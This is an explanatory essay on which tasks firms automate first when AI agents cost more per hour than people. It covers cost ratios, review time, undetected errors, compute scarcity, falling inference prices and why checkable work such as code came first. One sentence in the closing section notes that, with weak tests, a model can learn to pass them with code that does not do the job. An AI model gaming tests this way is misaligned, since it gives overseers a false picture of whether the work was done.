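# Which tasks get automated first when AI agents cost more per hour than people

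## How to tell whether automating a task pays

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, adapts as it works and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Businesses already use agents to write software, answer customers and look for security flaws. People disagree about which work agents will take over next, especially where an agent costs more than a person who could do the same job. A firm then needs some special reason to buy the agent. One prediction is that such reasons exist mainly in the most valuable and riskiest work, such as trading, security and law, and that autonomous agents will therefore arrive there first.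 Testing this prediction requires a way to tell whether automating a given task pays.

### What an hour of agent work means

An agent runs on a trained model, and using that model to do work is called inference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) distinguishes inference from training, which comes first. Both use compute, meaning the capacity of chips, software and data centres. Providers usually sell inference by the token, a small piece of text, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

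*Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) calculates the cost of a task by multiplying the tokens read and the tokens written by their respective prices and adding the two. At Anthropic's prices, an agent that reads five million tokens and writes 250,000 costs $40 for the reading and $10 for the writing, or $50 in total, before any discount for text it reads more than once. Token counts in the millions are plausible because, as *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an agent repeats a loop of reasoning, tool use and self-correction, and each pass uses more tokens.

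An agent's cost can be compared with a wage by dividing its bill by the hours a person would need for the same work. Dividing by the agent's own running time makes a fast agent look too expensive. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed. At that speed, an agent does an hour of a person's work in about seven minutes. If it spends $150 on inference in that time, it costs nearly $1,300 per hour of running time. A manager who compared that figure with a lawyer's $400 an hour would reject the agent, even though it does an hour of the lawyer's work for $150.

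The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), calculates an agent's hourly cost using human hours. Ord starts from a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Ord then divides the cost of a task of that length by the length itself. Claude 4.1 Opus had a time horizon of two hours, so its hourly cost is the cost of running it on a two-hour task, divided by two. The same method works for a task of any length, so an agent's hourly cost is the cost of using it to do work that would take a person one hour, however long the agent takes. The cost ratio is the agent's inference cost for a task divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. An agent at $150 an hour has a cost ratio of 6 against a worker at $25 an hour and 0.375 against one at $400 an hour, so the same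 agent can cost more than one worker and less than another.

The cost of an automated task should include failed attempts. Ord remarks that several hundred dollars an hour is a lot to pay for an agent that fails half the time. If one attempt costs $75 and half of all attempts succeed, an acceptable result costs $150 on average, but only if somebody can tell the successes from the failures.

### The adoption rule

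Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, give a compact rule for the firm's choice. Take a task that uses one hour of a person's time. The person costs the wage, *w*. The agent costs its compute plus the human time needed to review the output and put it right. The firm uses the agent when

pk/γ + wv ≤ w

Here *k* is the amount of compute the task demands, retries included. The Greek letter γ (gamma) is the efficiency with which the AI turns compute into work, so a better model needs only *k*/γ units. The price of a unit of compute is *p*. And *v* is the number of human hours that review and expected correction take for each acceptable result. Solving for *k* gives the most compute-hungry task that is still worth handing over:

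k* = γ(1 − v)w/p

Tasks that need less compute than *k*\* go to the agent, and the rest stay with people. This cutoff falls when compute gets more expensive and rises when efficiency improves. In Esposito and Zhang's model, all firms draw on one supply of compute, so the price each firm pays rises with total use.

The firm saves only the part of the hour not spent on review, which is the factor (1 − *v*). If checking and fixing the output takes as long as doing the job, *v* is 1, the cutoff is zero, and the firm should not use the agent even if compute is free.

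Esposito and Zhang use a single wage for the whole economy, but a firm can use the wage of the particular worker. Suppose an agent costs $150 per hour of human work, which is *pk*/γ in the rule. This assumed figure is high compared with the mean costs in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which range from $3.90 to $89.90 per research task, depending on the model. If a customer support worker costs $25 an hour, the agent is more expensive even without review. If a lawyer costs $400 an hour, and a lawyer at the same rate needs half an hour to review the agent's output, review costs $200 and the total is $350, so the agent saves $50. The agent remains cheaper as long as review takes less than 37.5 minutes.

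So far, the rule seems to support the prediction about valuable work. When agents are expensive, automation pays only for tasks done by highly paid workers, and this follows without any appeal to risk or prestige. But the rule leaves out two things. The first is the fixed cost of fitting an agent into a firm's systems, which Esposito and Zhang set aside for established workflows. If automation saves $50 a task, a $100,000 integration project needs 2,000 tasks to break even, and more once the firm discounts future savings. The second, which matters more here, is undetected mistakes. The model assumes that both methods deliver the same accepted output, with no mistakes getting past the reviewer.

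### Errors that slip through

Some mistakes get past reviewers, and people make them too. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, therefore give each candidate for a task, human or AI, both a direct cost *C* and a risk *R*. For people, the risk includes operational errors, absence and staff turnover. For AI, it includes unreliable output, breaches of rules and damage to reputation. The firm gives the task to the candidate with the lowest *C* + λ*R*, where λ (lambda) is how much the firm minds risk, so an agent with a lower direct cost can still lose the task to a person if its risk is high enough. The theorem is close to a definition, and Banerjee and colleagues take the sizes of the risks as given, so a firm cannot use the model to work out whether its agent is safe enough.

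A simple version of the comparison adds the expected loss from unnoticed errors to each side. This is the chance that the task is done wrongly and nobody notices in time, multiplied by *L*, the stakes, or how much would be lost if that happened.

In the lawyer example, the agent costs $350 and the lawyer $400 before counting undetected errors. If each such error costs $10,000 and survives review in 2% of the agent's tasks and 1% of the lawyer's, errors add an average of $200 per task to the agent's cost and $100 to the lawyer's. The lawyer is then cheaper, at $500 against $550. If the agent's error rate is 0.5% instead, its total is $400 and the agent is cheaper.

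Varying the stakes while holding everything else fixed shows what is going on.

| Cost of an undetected error | Agent, 2% slip through | Agent, 0.5% slip through | Lawyer, 1% slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $350 | $350 | $400 |
| $5,000 | $450 | $375 | $450 |
| $10,000 | $550 | $400 | $500 |
| $100,000 | $2,350 | $850 | $1,400 |

If an undetected mistake costs nothing, the option with the lower direct cost is better. If it costs $5,000, the less reliable agent and the lawyer tie. If it costs $100,000, the $50 saved by using the agent is negligible, and the better choice is whichever makes fewer undetected mistakes, whether agent or person.

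The same arithmetic gives the firm's error tolerance, the highest rate of undetected errors at which the agent doesn't lose the firm money. At stakes of $10,000, the $50 saving covers the expected cost of an extra half a percentage point of errors over the lawyer's 1%, so the agent breaks even at 1.5%. At $100,000 it breaks even at 1.05%, so its error rate can be only 0.05 percentage points higher than the lawyer's.

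The firm could perhaps pay for a more accurate agent, but the last stretch of accuracy tends to be the most expensive. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated how performance responds to more data, more training and larger models, and found steeply diminishing returns. Going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than getting to good. Their measurements come from computer vision, so applying them to agents that draft contracts is an extrapolation, though Li and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for language models. In their model, a firm chooses among no automation, full automation and a range of mixtures. A mixture is often cheapest, with the AI doing what it does cheaply and people doing the rest. Having the lawyer spend half an hour on the agent's draft is already such a mixture. More review would catch more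 errors but take more of the lawyer's time, and deciding how much is worthwhile is a separate problem.

A firm's estimate of *L* counts only the losses that fall on the firm. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it can be privately rational for companies to deploy agents they have not verified, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. If the $10,000 loss in the example falls on a client who never finds out whom to blame, the firm works from the top row of the table and uses the agent whatever its error rate.

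### Wage, margin and stakes

"High-value work" can mean work that pays well, work that makes a lot of money when it goes right, or work that loses a lot when it goes wrong. Trading, security and law fit all three descriptions, which makes the three easy to confuse, but each affects the decision to automate quite differently.

A person's wage, which should include benefits and other employment costs, is the most a firm will pay for an agent that does the same job. *AlphaEval* (2026), an evaluation of agents on production tasks, multiplies the hourly rate by 1.3 for US workers and then by the hours the task takes. It labels the result "value", but this is a replacement cost. The finished work may be worth far more or somewhat less to the buyer.

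The margin on a task is what the finished work is worth to the buyer minus what it costs to get it done. A support worker on $25 an hour who talks a customer out of cancelling a $100,000 contract produces a large margin. If an agent would do equally well, the contract is worth $100,000 either way, so its value cancels out of the comparison, leaving the worker's $25 against the agent's $150. A large margin is therefore a reason to get the task done, but it doesn't determine who should do it. Anyone who predicts that expensive agents will go to lucrative work has to explain why the value doesn't cancel.

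The stakes of a task are also separate from the wage of the person doing it. A pharmacy clerk who types dosages into a computer earns a modest wage, but one wrong digit can cause disaster. A copywriter on a high day rate who sends a client twenty slogans risks very little, since the client will throw out the bad ones. Wages and stakes often rise together, so to tell which of them is driving adoption, we have to look at tasks where one is high and the other is low.

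### Paying more for the agent than for the person

When the cost ratio is above 1, the agent costs more than the person it would replace, even before counting the cost of review. Automating the task then pays only if speed, quality, parallel work or a shortage of people makes up the difference.

A faster result can be worth paying extra for. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly. Suppose a person paid $100 an hour takes an hour to do a task, and an agent does it in seven minutes for $150. The firm pays $50 more to get the result 53 minutes sooner, which makes sense if delay costs it more than about $57 an hour. If a colleague on the same wage then spends half an hour reviewing the agent's work, the firm pays $100 more to save 23 minutes, and delay has to cost more than about $260 an hour. Some trading desks would pay that, but most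 offices would not. A slow agent can also waste the time of anyone waiting for it. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) values users' waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and finds that this cost can exceed the inference bill.

A more expensive agent can be worth using if it makes fewer errors, especially when errors are costly. The agent costs $125 more than the $25 support worker. If half a percentage point fewer of its tasks contain undetected errors, each error would have to cost $25,000 for the agent to break even. Errors on support tickets rarely cost that much, but a flaw in a bank's payment system easily could.

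A firm can run fifty copies of an agent tonight and none tomorrow, which no employer can do with staff. But people have to review the results, which limits how much work the firm can run in parallel. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) models the costs of teams that mix developers and agents, and allows for teams that deploy more agents than their developers can supervise. If each task takes half an hour to review, one reviewer can get through sixteen tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents the firm runs.

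A shortage of people changes the comparison. Suppose every qualified lawyer is busy until Monday, and the contract is worth $2,000 today and nothing on Monday. The $400 a lawyer would cost doesn't matter, and a competent agent pays even at a total cost of $1,000. The margin no longer cancels, because no person is available to do the work in time. Of the four reasons, this one most directly supports the idea that costly agents go to the most valuable work.

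Three views of which tasks get automated first emphasize different terms of the rule. The first is that while agents are expensive, they will go to the most valuable and riskiest work, where wages, margins and stakes are high enough to justify the price. The second is that the order depends on what agents can do well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly, so on this view cost is a temporary obstacle. The third is that the order depends on *v*, the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short bursts of code, which a person can check in seconds. The first and third views differ most clearly on legal work. Complicated contracts should be automated early on the first view, because wages and stakes are high, but late on the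 third, because they take a long time to check.

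## The view that costly agents go to the most valuable work first

For years, developers made models more capable mainly by using more compute in training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord considered what would change if the gains came instead from inference, with a trained model working longer on each task. Training is a one-time cost, but inference costs money every time the model runs, and using ten times as much can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use. Ord would have expected from earlier trends that the first AI systems to match people at a job would cost much less than people do. If the gains come from inference, those systems may at first cost more.

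Agents needn't be expensive on every task, because users can choose how much inference to buy for each one. Developers can't target training this way, since a bigger model costs more to run on everything. Ord's example is spending 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard maths problem and the normal amount on questions that need only intuition. If an ordinary answer costs 20 cents, one with 1,000 times the inference costs $200. Hardly anyone would pay that for a recipe, but a company whose product depends on a proof might pay it readily. Users will therefore probably spend the most on inference where a better answer is worth a lot.

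Some valuable tasks gain much more from extra inference than others, though. Ord expects the largest gains where people can check a solution objectively, as in some maths and programming, and also sees promise in work that calls for methodical reasoning or takes people a long time. Drafting a merger agreement is slow and methodical, but no test can prove the agreement sound. In a revised version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord adds that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, so a client can't always get a better contract by spending more.

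Heavy inference also limits how many tasks a new model can take on. Once training ends, a developer can use the same chips to run copies of the model. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, and someone has to decide which ones.

Ord described the likely sequence in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. If a system did human-level work for 10 cents an hour, companies would try to use it for all kinds of jobs. At $10,000 an hour, it might change very little at first. As the price fell to $5,000, then $2,000, then $1,000, new groups would start using it at each step.

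The first users needn't be trading desks or law firms. Ord pointed out that safety researchers could study such a system, and world leaders could see it demonstrated, before it became cheap enough to transform society. A six-hour demonstration of superhuman intelligence at the United Nations might be worth even $1 million an hour. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that if prices fell tenfold each year, researchers paying $10,000 an hour today would be studying what will cost $10 an hour in three years. Ord warned that prices will eventually stop falling, perhaps while the system is still too expensive for almost all tasks. He also worried that the company that built the system might use huge amounts of inference on its own important work without the public knowing.

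### What else the compute could do

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argued that AI might stay expensive for ordinary tasks even after it becomes better than people at everything. The world has finite compute at any moment, so using it on one task means giving up another. The true cost of using AI on a task is therefore its opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same compute. Smith was defending the prospects of human workers, but the argument also bears on which tasks firms automate first.

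Smith reposted the essay on the blog Noahpinion in 2026 with its original example. Suppose a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by handling a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor would produce $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Smith concludes that the compute should go to engineering and the human should see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at seeing patients. Together they produce $2,200, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and nobody does the engineering.

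The example leaves out the human engineer. If one is available and would produce $1,900, putting the AI in the clinic and the human engineer on the engineering yields $2,900, while Smith's arrangement yields $2,200 and leaves the engineer idle. The compute should go to medicine, even though engineering is more valuable, because AI produces $800 more than a person would in medicine and only $100 more in engineering. Scarce compute goes to the most valuable work only if people can't do that work nearly as well, or if everyone who can is already busy.

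Some companies ration compute in roughly the way Smith describes. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, published in April 2026, recounts how Microsoft's cloud business missed investors' expectations because the company had kept chips for itself. According to its finance chief, Amy Hood, Microsoft gave chips first to its own products, such as its office and coding assistants, then to research, and then to cloud customers. Its own products were more profitable, both per sale and over the life of a customer. This supports the idea that companies use scarce compute for the most profitable work, but not the idea that they use it for the riskiest work, since tasks like drafting emails carry little risk.

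*Stratechery* also discusses Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially offered only to a limited number of companies for security work. Anthropic said it limited access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Stratechery* adds that Anthropic was already short of compute and that the chosen companies were able and willing to pay. The case fits the prediction about valuable and risky work but supports it only weakly, because a cautious developer with plenty of compute might have made the same choice.

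The main objection to Smith is that people can build more compute. In an email exchange published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman asked why a society that cared only about material wealth wouldn't put its entire surplus into chip factories. Land, electricity and materials that now support people could support more AI. Smith had cited Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman replied that the world could still build more factories, older-generation ones if necessary, and Smith agreed.

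Smith replied that the argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Smith conceded that it was an open question whether technology would provide one, but said a government could create one by capping the electricity that data centres use. This is a large concession on whether people will still have well-paid jobs in the long run, but it matters much less for which tasks are automated first. Newman accepts that compute is limited in the short term, and buyers still have to compete for existing chips while new factories are being built.

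Other readers objected that compute would become so abundant that its opportunity cost would stop mattering. Smith answered that this could not happen, however abundant compute became, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI. Luis Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) shows that this answer assumes there will never be enough compute to handle every valuable problem. In Garicano's model, compute has a price only while this is true. If compute outgrows the supply of problems, some of it sits idle, its price falls to zero, and nobody has to reserve it for the best uses.

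Entrepreneurs can prevent this by turning vague needs into tasks an AI can attempt, which means specifying the job, supplying the data and verifying the result. If an AI creates $100 of value on such a task and preparing the task costs $70, $30 is left to pay for compute. If preparation costs $100 or more, nobody creates the task. Smith is right as long as new uses remain profitable to set up. That is an assumption about people's needs and the cost of checking results, and it doesn't follow from opportunity cost alone. In 2026 the assumption looked safe enough, since Microsoft and Anthropic were both turning away work for lack of chips.

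### When a task is worth its compute

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, turns the scarcity argument into a model. The Yale economist imagines an economy in which AI can do every kind of valuable work, given enough compute. The amount of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the compute devoted to the task, and α (alpha) is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. A task with an α of 50 takes 50 units of compute to do what one worker does in, say, an hour.

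Suppose that people currently do all of a task. In a competitive market their wage, *W*, equals the value of one more unit of their work. A firm could get that unit from α units of compute instead. Let *A* be the value of a unit of compute in its best use elsewhere. Moving α units to this task gives up *A*·α and gains *W*, so automation pays once

W ≥ A·α, or equivalently W/α ≥ A

This is Esposito and Zhang's single-firm rule with review time set to zero. Restrepo also explains where the price of compute comes from. *A* is Smith's opportunity cost, measured across the whole economy.

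In the model, a task's value can affect the choice between an agent and a person because the economy has a limited number of skilled people. A more valuable task bids up their wage, which makes automation more attractive. For a single firm that can hire at a fixed wage, the task's value cancels out of the comparison.

But the wage is only half of the ratio. The figures below are invented, and they hold wages fixed for simplicity.

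| An hour of human work | Wage | Compute needed | Automation pays once a unit of compute costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine contracts | $400 | 40 units | $10 |
| Customer support | $25 | 5 units | $5 |
| Complicated contracts | $400 | 200 units | $2 |

As compute gets cheaper, AI takes over routine contracts first, then customer support, then complicated contracts. The lawyer earns sixteen times as much as the support worker, but complicated contracts come last because they need forty times as much compute as support. Restrepo's model therefore supports the "most valuable first" view only if "most valuable" means the highest value per unit of compute, rather than the highest wage or the largest sum of money.

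Restrepo uses the term "compute-binding transition" for the path on which this ordering matters. In this transition, AI becomes able to do a task, but firms wait to automate it until the economy has enough compute to make that worthwhile. The rival view about ability describes the opposite path, on which firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it.

Proposition 7 of the paper describes the compute-binding path. It assumes that all work is essential to growth and that more compute in one area raises the value of labour in others. As compute accumulates, *A* falls steadily. Within any one skill, firms then automate tasks in order, from those that need the least compute to those that need the most. Workers with the same skill can move between tasks, so they earn the same wage, *W*, in all of them. The order therefore depends only on α, and the task with the smallest α reaches the cutoff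 first.

Workers then gradually move from the automated task to the others, and their wage falls in step with *A* as they do. Once they have all left, it rises again until it reaches the cutoff for the next task, and the process repeats. When only the task that needs the most compute is left, people keep doing it alongside AI, at a wage equal to the value of the compute they save.

This is a problem for the prediction about legal work. If complicated contracts take more compute than routine ones, Proposition 7 puts them among the last tasks lawyers hand over. Law firms might well be the first to use expensive agents, because lawyers' wages are high, but they would start with their easier work. The proposition doesn't rank lawyers against traders or support workers. That ranking requires the ratio *W*/α for each occupation, and α can't be determined from a job title.

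### What a growing economy can't do without

Restrepo also distinguishes work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work must keep expanding for output to grow without limit, and if it doesn't, its value rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming extremely valuable. In the long run all bottleneck work is automated, but people may keep doing some supplementary work because their wages are too low to justify the compute.

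As illustrations, Restrepo lists energy production, logistics, science and national security among the possible bottlenecks, and customer support, judicial work, hospitality and literature among the possible supplementary tasks. The inclusion of national security gives some support to the idea that agents will take on security work, though it covers far more than software flaws. Listing judicial work as supplementary counts against the idea that they will take on legal work, although deciding cases is different from drafting contracts. Trading is on neither list. Being a bottleneck means that a task will be automated eventually, but it could still be automated last.

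Science is the one kind of work for which Restrepo derives an early priority. Production work adds to output today, while scientific work makes all later production more efficient. Proposition 11 gives the share of compute that a society seeking the greatest welfare would devote to science in the long run:

λ* = g / (βρ + (1 + β)θg)

Here *g* is the growth rate of compute, ρ (rho) is how heavily society discounts the future, and β (beta) measures how quickly new discoveries get harder to make. The last term, θ (theta, which Restrepo writes as γ), measures how much people dislike unequal consumption over time. If compute grows by 20% a year, the discount rate is 2%, and β and θ are both 1, science gets 48% of all compute. If θ is 2 instead, science gets 24%.

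Those are long-run shares. An economy that starts with less scientific knowledge than its research resources could support should give science more than the long-run share at first, then reduce that share over time. Research is therefore the model's clearest case for sending scarce compute somewhere early, because it raises future productivity. Proposition 11 describes what would be best for society. A market could give science less, because a company that makes a discovery usually captures only part of its value. AI developers may be an exception, since better models benefit them directly. This fits Ord's worry that they will use their most expensive systems on their own work.

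### From valuable work to risky work

The nearest historical precedent is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine invented in the 1760s that let one woman spin many threads at once. It was worth buying in England, where labour was expensive relative to capital, but not in France, where labour was cheaper. At the prices in Robert Allen's *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007), a small jenny cost an English spinner about 134 days' full-time pay and a French spinner about 311. In Allen's central case, it saved a part-time spinner about 67 days of work a year, which made the return on the investment 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, when other investments returned about 15%. Britain reportedly had around 20,000 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support.

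Economic historians dispute the calculation. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object that Allen assumes a spinner makes no more yarn with the jenny than before and leaves it idle most of the time. If she works her old hours and sells the extra yarn, the jenny returns 54% in France and 139% in England, so it pays in both. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, found from more than 2,500 records of spinners' earnings that wages were low and did not rise in the eighteenth century. Allen rejected this evidence in *Spinning their wheels* (2020), and Humphries and Schneider replied in *Losing the thread* with a larger dataset that again showed low wages. Even if Allen is right that high wages relative to the machine's price encouraged automation, the precedent supports only part of the prediction,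 because hand spinning was neither lucrative for the spinner nor especially risky.

The theoretical arguments also leave out risk. In his equation, Restrepo treats a unit of work from AI as a perfect substitute for a unit from a person, with no chance that either goes wrong. Smith likewise takes the quality of the result as given in his dollar figures. Both rank tasks by what compute can produce, without considering how much a failure would matter.

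One could try to account for a task's stakes through the wage, since employers may pay more for people they trust with dangerous work, and a higher wage brings automation forward. But higher stakes can also raise α. Restrepo suggests that extra compute could make up for AI's shortcomings in roles such as therapist, and the model can represent this as a higher α. Dangerous work requires unusual accuracy, which was disproportionately expensive in Li and colleagues' computer vision measurements. Suppose an acceptable error rate on complicated contracts requires ten times the compute, or 2,000 units instead of 200. Automation then pays only once a unit costs 20 cents instead of $2. The lawyer's wage would have to rise from $400 an hour to $4,000 to cancel the delay.

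Extra risk doesn't make a task more attractive when nobody else is available to do it. Take two tasks that each need 100 units of compute. The first is worth $5,000 but carries a 2% chance of an undetected error that costs $100,000. The expected loss is $2,000, which leaves $3,000, or $30 per unit of compute. The second is worth $4,000 but carries no risk of serious harm, so it yields $40 per unit and should come first. When compute is scarce, a riskier task should come after a safer one with the same benefit. If a person could do the risky task, high stakes would favour the agent only if it made fewer undetected errors than the person, and scarce compute is no reason to expect that.

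The prediction is more plausible if "risky" refers to the losses that the work prevents. Finding a flaw in a bank's payment system can be worth millions because it prevents theft. If the agent finds nothing, the bank is roughly where it started, provided that the agent breaks nothing and nobody takes an empty report as proof of safety. By contrast, a trading agent can lose the firm's money directly with a bad order, and an error in a contract may go unnoticed for years before it costs the client money. Of the three usual examples, security therefore has the strongest case for early automation on this view, because an agent there can prevent very large losses without necessarily being able to cause them.

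## The view that ability, not price, sets the order

Ord's prediction and Restrepo's compute-binding path both depend on a delay between when AI can first do a task and when using it becomes profitable. On the rival view, this delay is short or doesn't exist. Agents tend to be cheap on the tasks they can do. On software tasks near the limit of what models can finish, they cost about 3% of a person's pay. If that is typical, price prevents the automation of very few tasks. People keep their work because agents can't do it yet, and firms automate tasks in the order models become able to do them.

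### Automation as soon as it is possible

Restrepo calls this path the "algorithm-binding transition". Each task has a date, *T*, on which AI becomes able to do it. Before *T*, no amount of compute is enough, so α, the compute needed per unit of human work, is infinite. At *T*, α becomes finite. On this path, compute is so plentiful that the condition for automation, *W* ≥ *A*·α, holds as soon as α is finite, and firms automate the task at once.

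If a unit of compute cost only 50 cents in the invented example of contracts and customer support, the compute to do an hour of human work would cost $20 for routine contracts, $2.50 for support and $100 for complicated contracts, against wages of $400, $25 and $400. Compute would be much cheaper than wages for all three tasks, so price would no longer determine which was automated first. If models learned to handle complicated contracts first, law firms would automate those first, even though they need the most compute.

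When compute is the limiting factor, workers leave an automated task gradually and their wages change smoothly. In Restrepo's Proposition 8, by contrast, employment in a task drops as soon as AI learns it, and the workers move to other tasks that use the same skill. Their wage can jump down, or up if automation makes the economy productive enough. When AI learns the last of those tasks, the workers lose the premium they earned for being the only ones who could do it, and their wage falls in one step to the value of the compute that would replace them.

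The value of compute can jump too, because each newly possible task is another use for the same chips. A large enough jump could make earlier automation unprofitable again. Restrepo rules this out by defining this path as one where automated tasks stay automated, so compute has to remain cheap relative to wages even as AI becomes able to do more valuable work. Chips can still be scarce. In the example, the price of compute could quadruple to $2 a unit before automating complicated contracts became unprofitable.

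It can be hard to tell whether AI is unable to do a task or merely too expensive. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers a case where physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. If compute grows about 22% a year, AI takes over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. The inputs are rough guesses, but in this case an employer would say for about 80 years that AI can't do physical work.

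### How long an agent costs more than a person

Even an ability that starts out expensive gets cheaper. Suppose an agent first costs *R* times as much as a person, and the price of the same ability falls by a factor of *f* each year. After *t* years the cost ratio is *R*/*f*ᵗ, which reaches 1 when

t = ln R / ln f

This is how long the agent costs more than the person. If *R* is 5 and *f* is 10, the period lasts 0.7 years, or about eight months. If the agent instead starts at 50 times the person's cost, the period is only one year longer. The formula assumes that wages stay fixed and prices fall steadily, and it ignores the cost of review.

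In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI gives several reasons for the fall in cost. Developers train small models to imitate large ones (distillation) and find ways to run models with less computation, and chips improve. Newer models also often need fewer tokens. One model used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard maths questions, and another needed about 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

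The best current estimate of *f* is 13. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill, and found that the price had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. A score of 75% cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest when an ability is new, at 75× a year, and slows to 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

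Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at 5× to 10× a year, with 31× for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7× for the lowest. Epoch AI had earlier reported 9× to 900×, depending on the level of performance, but its figures were for the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

| Yearly fall in price | Dear period if the agent starts at 5 times a person's cost | If it starts at 50 times |
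|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 3 years | 7 years |
| 5× | 12 months | 29 months |
| 10× | 8 months | 20 months |
| 13× | 8 months | 18 months |
| 75× | 4 months | 11 months |
| 900× | 3 months | 7 months |

The slowest rate in the table also matches the main estimate in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which adjusts models' list prices for capability. Zhu found that adjusted prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. This is consistent with Roodman's estimate because Zhu measures prices across the whole market, while Roodman follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score. A firm that shops around should expect a decline closer to Roodman's figure. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

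Prices fall mainly when new models arrive, so firms benefit greatly from shopping around. Zhu found that the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. At that rate, a firm that never switched models would need 23 years to bring a cost ratio of 5 down to 1. However, a firm has to test the agent again each time it switches.

For the kind of work agents do, it seems safer to assume that prices fall 5× to 10× a year than 13×. Exam questions and chess puzzles differ from real jobs, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The only software benchmark in Gundlach and colleagues' study gave 4.7×, but from so little data that the price might have risen. Some of the fall also comes from shrinking profit margins, which can't shrink forever. Open models sell close to cost because anyone can run them, and their prices fell about 4.6× a year.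 Even at that rate, a fivefold cost disadvantage would disappear in about a year.

### Why code and maths came first

If ability sets the order, the order depends on what developers can train models to do. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a developer who can check the answer doesn't need to show the model how to reach it, because the model can find a way by trial and error.

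One common training method has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the scores. Suppose two of eight attempts at a programming task pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the successful attempts more likely because they score 0.75 above the average, and the failures less likely because they score 0.25 below it. If all eight fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. For this method to work, a task has to be easy to score and the model has to succeed at it some of the time.

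Training takes a huge number of attempts, so it helps a lot if a program can score them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as areas where this is possible. For example, a program can run tests on a piece of code or check each step of a proof. The score needn't be perfect, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that it has to be reliable enough for a higher score to mean better work. If the tests are weak, a model can learn to pass them with code that doesn't do the job.

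However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that automatic scores tend to capture only a narrow kind of quality and miss things like tone and helpfulness. For work that no program can score, such as a merger agreement, developers can use a reward model, which is a second AI trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its scores can also be wrong.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training with an automatic checker to training with a reward model. On a test of open-ended answers, models trained with an automatic checker scored 29.9 after training on maths and 35.1 after training on varied questions from the web. Another model trained on 46 times as many web questions scored only 30.3. A model trained on chat requests with a reward model scored 61.2 and nearly matched the maths-trained model on maths and code. So models can learn maths without automatic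 scoring, but training on maths does little for open-ended work.

This suggests an order for trading, security and law. Security should come early, because an attack either gets into the system or doesn't. Trading is harder to place, because a program can easily calculate what a strategy would have earned on last year's prices, but that is a poor guide to what it will earn tomorrow. Complicated contracts should come late, because their flaws take a long time to show up. Both the ability view and the "most valuable first" view put security early, but only the ability view puts complicated contracts late.

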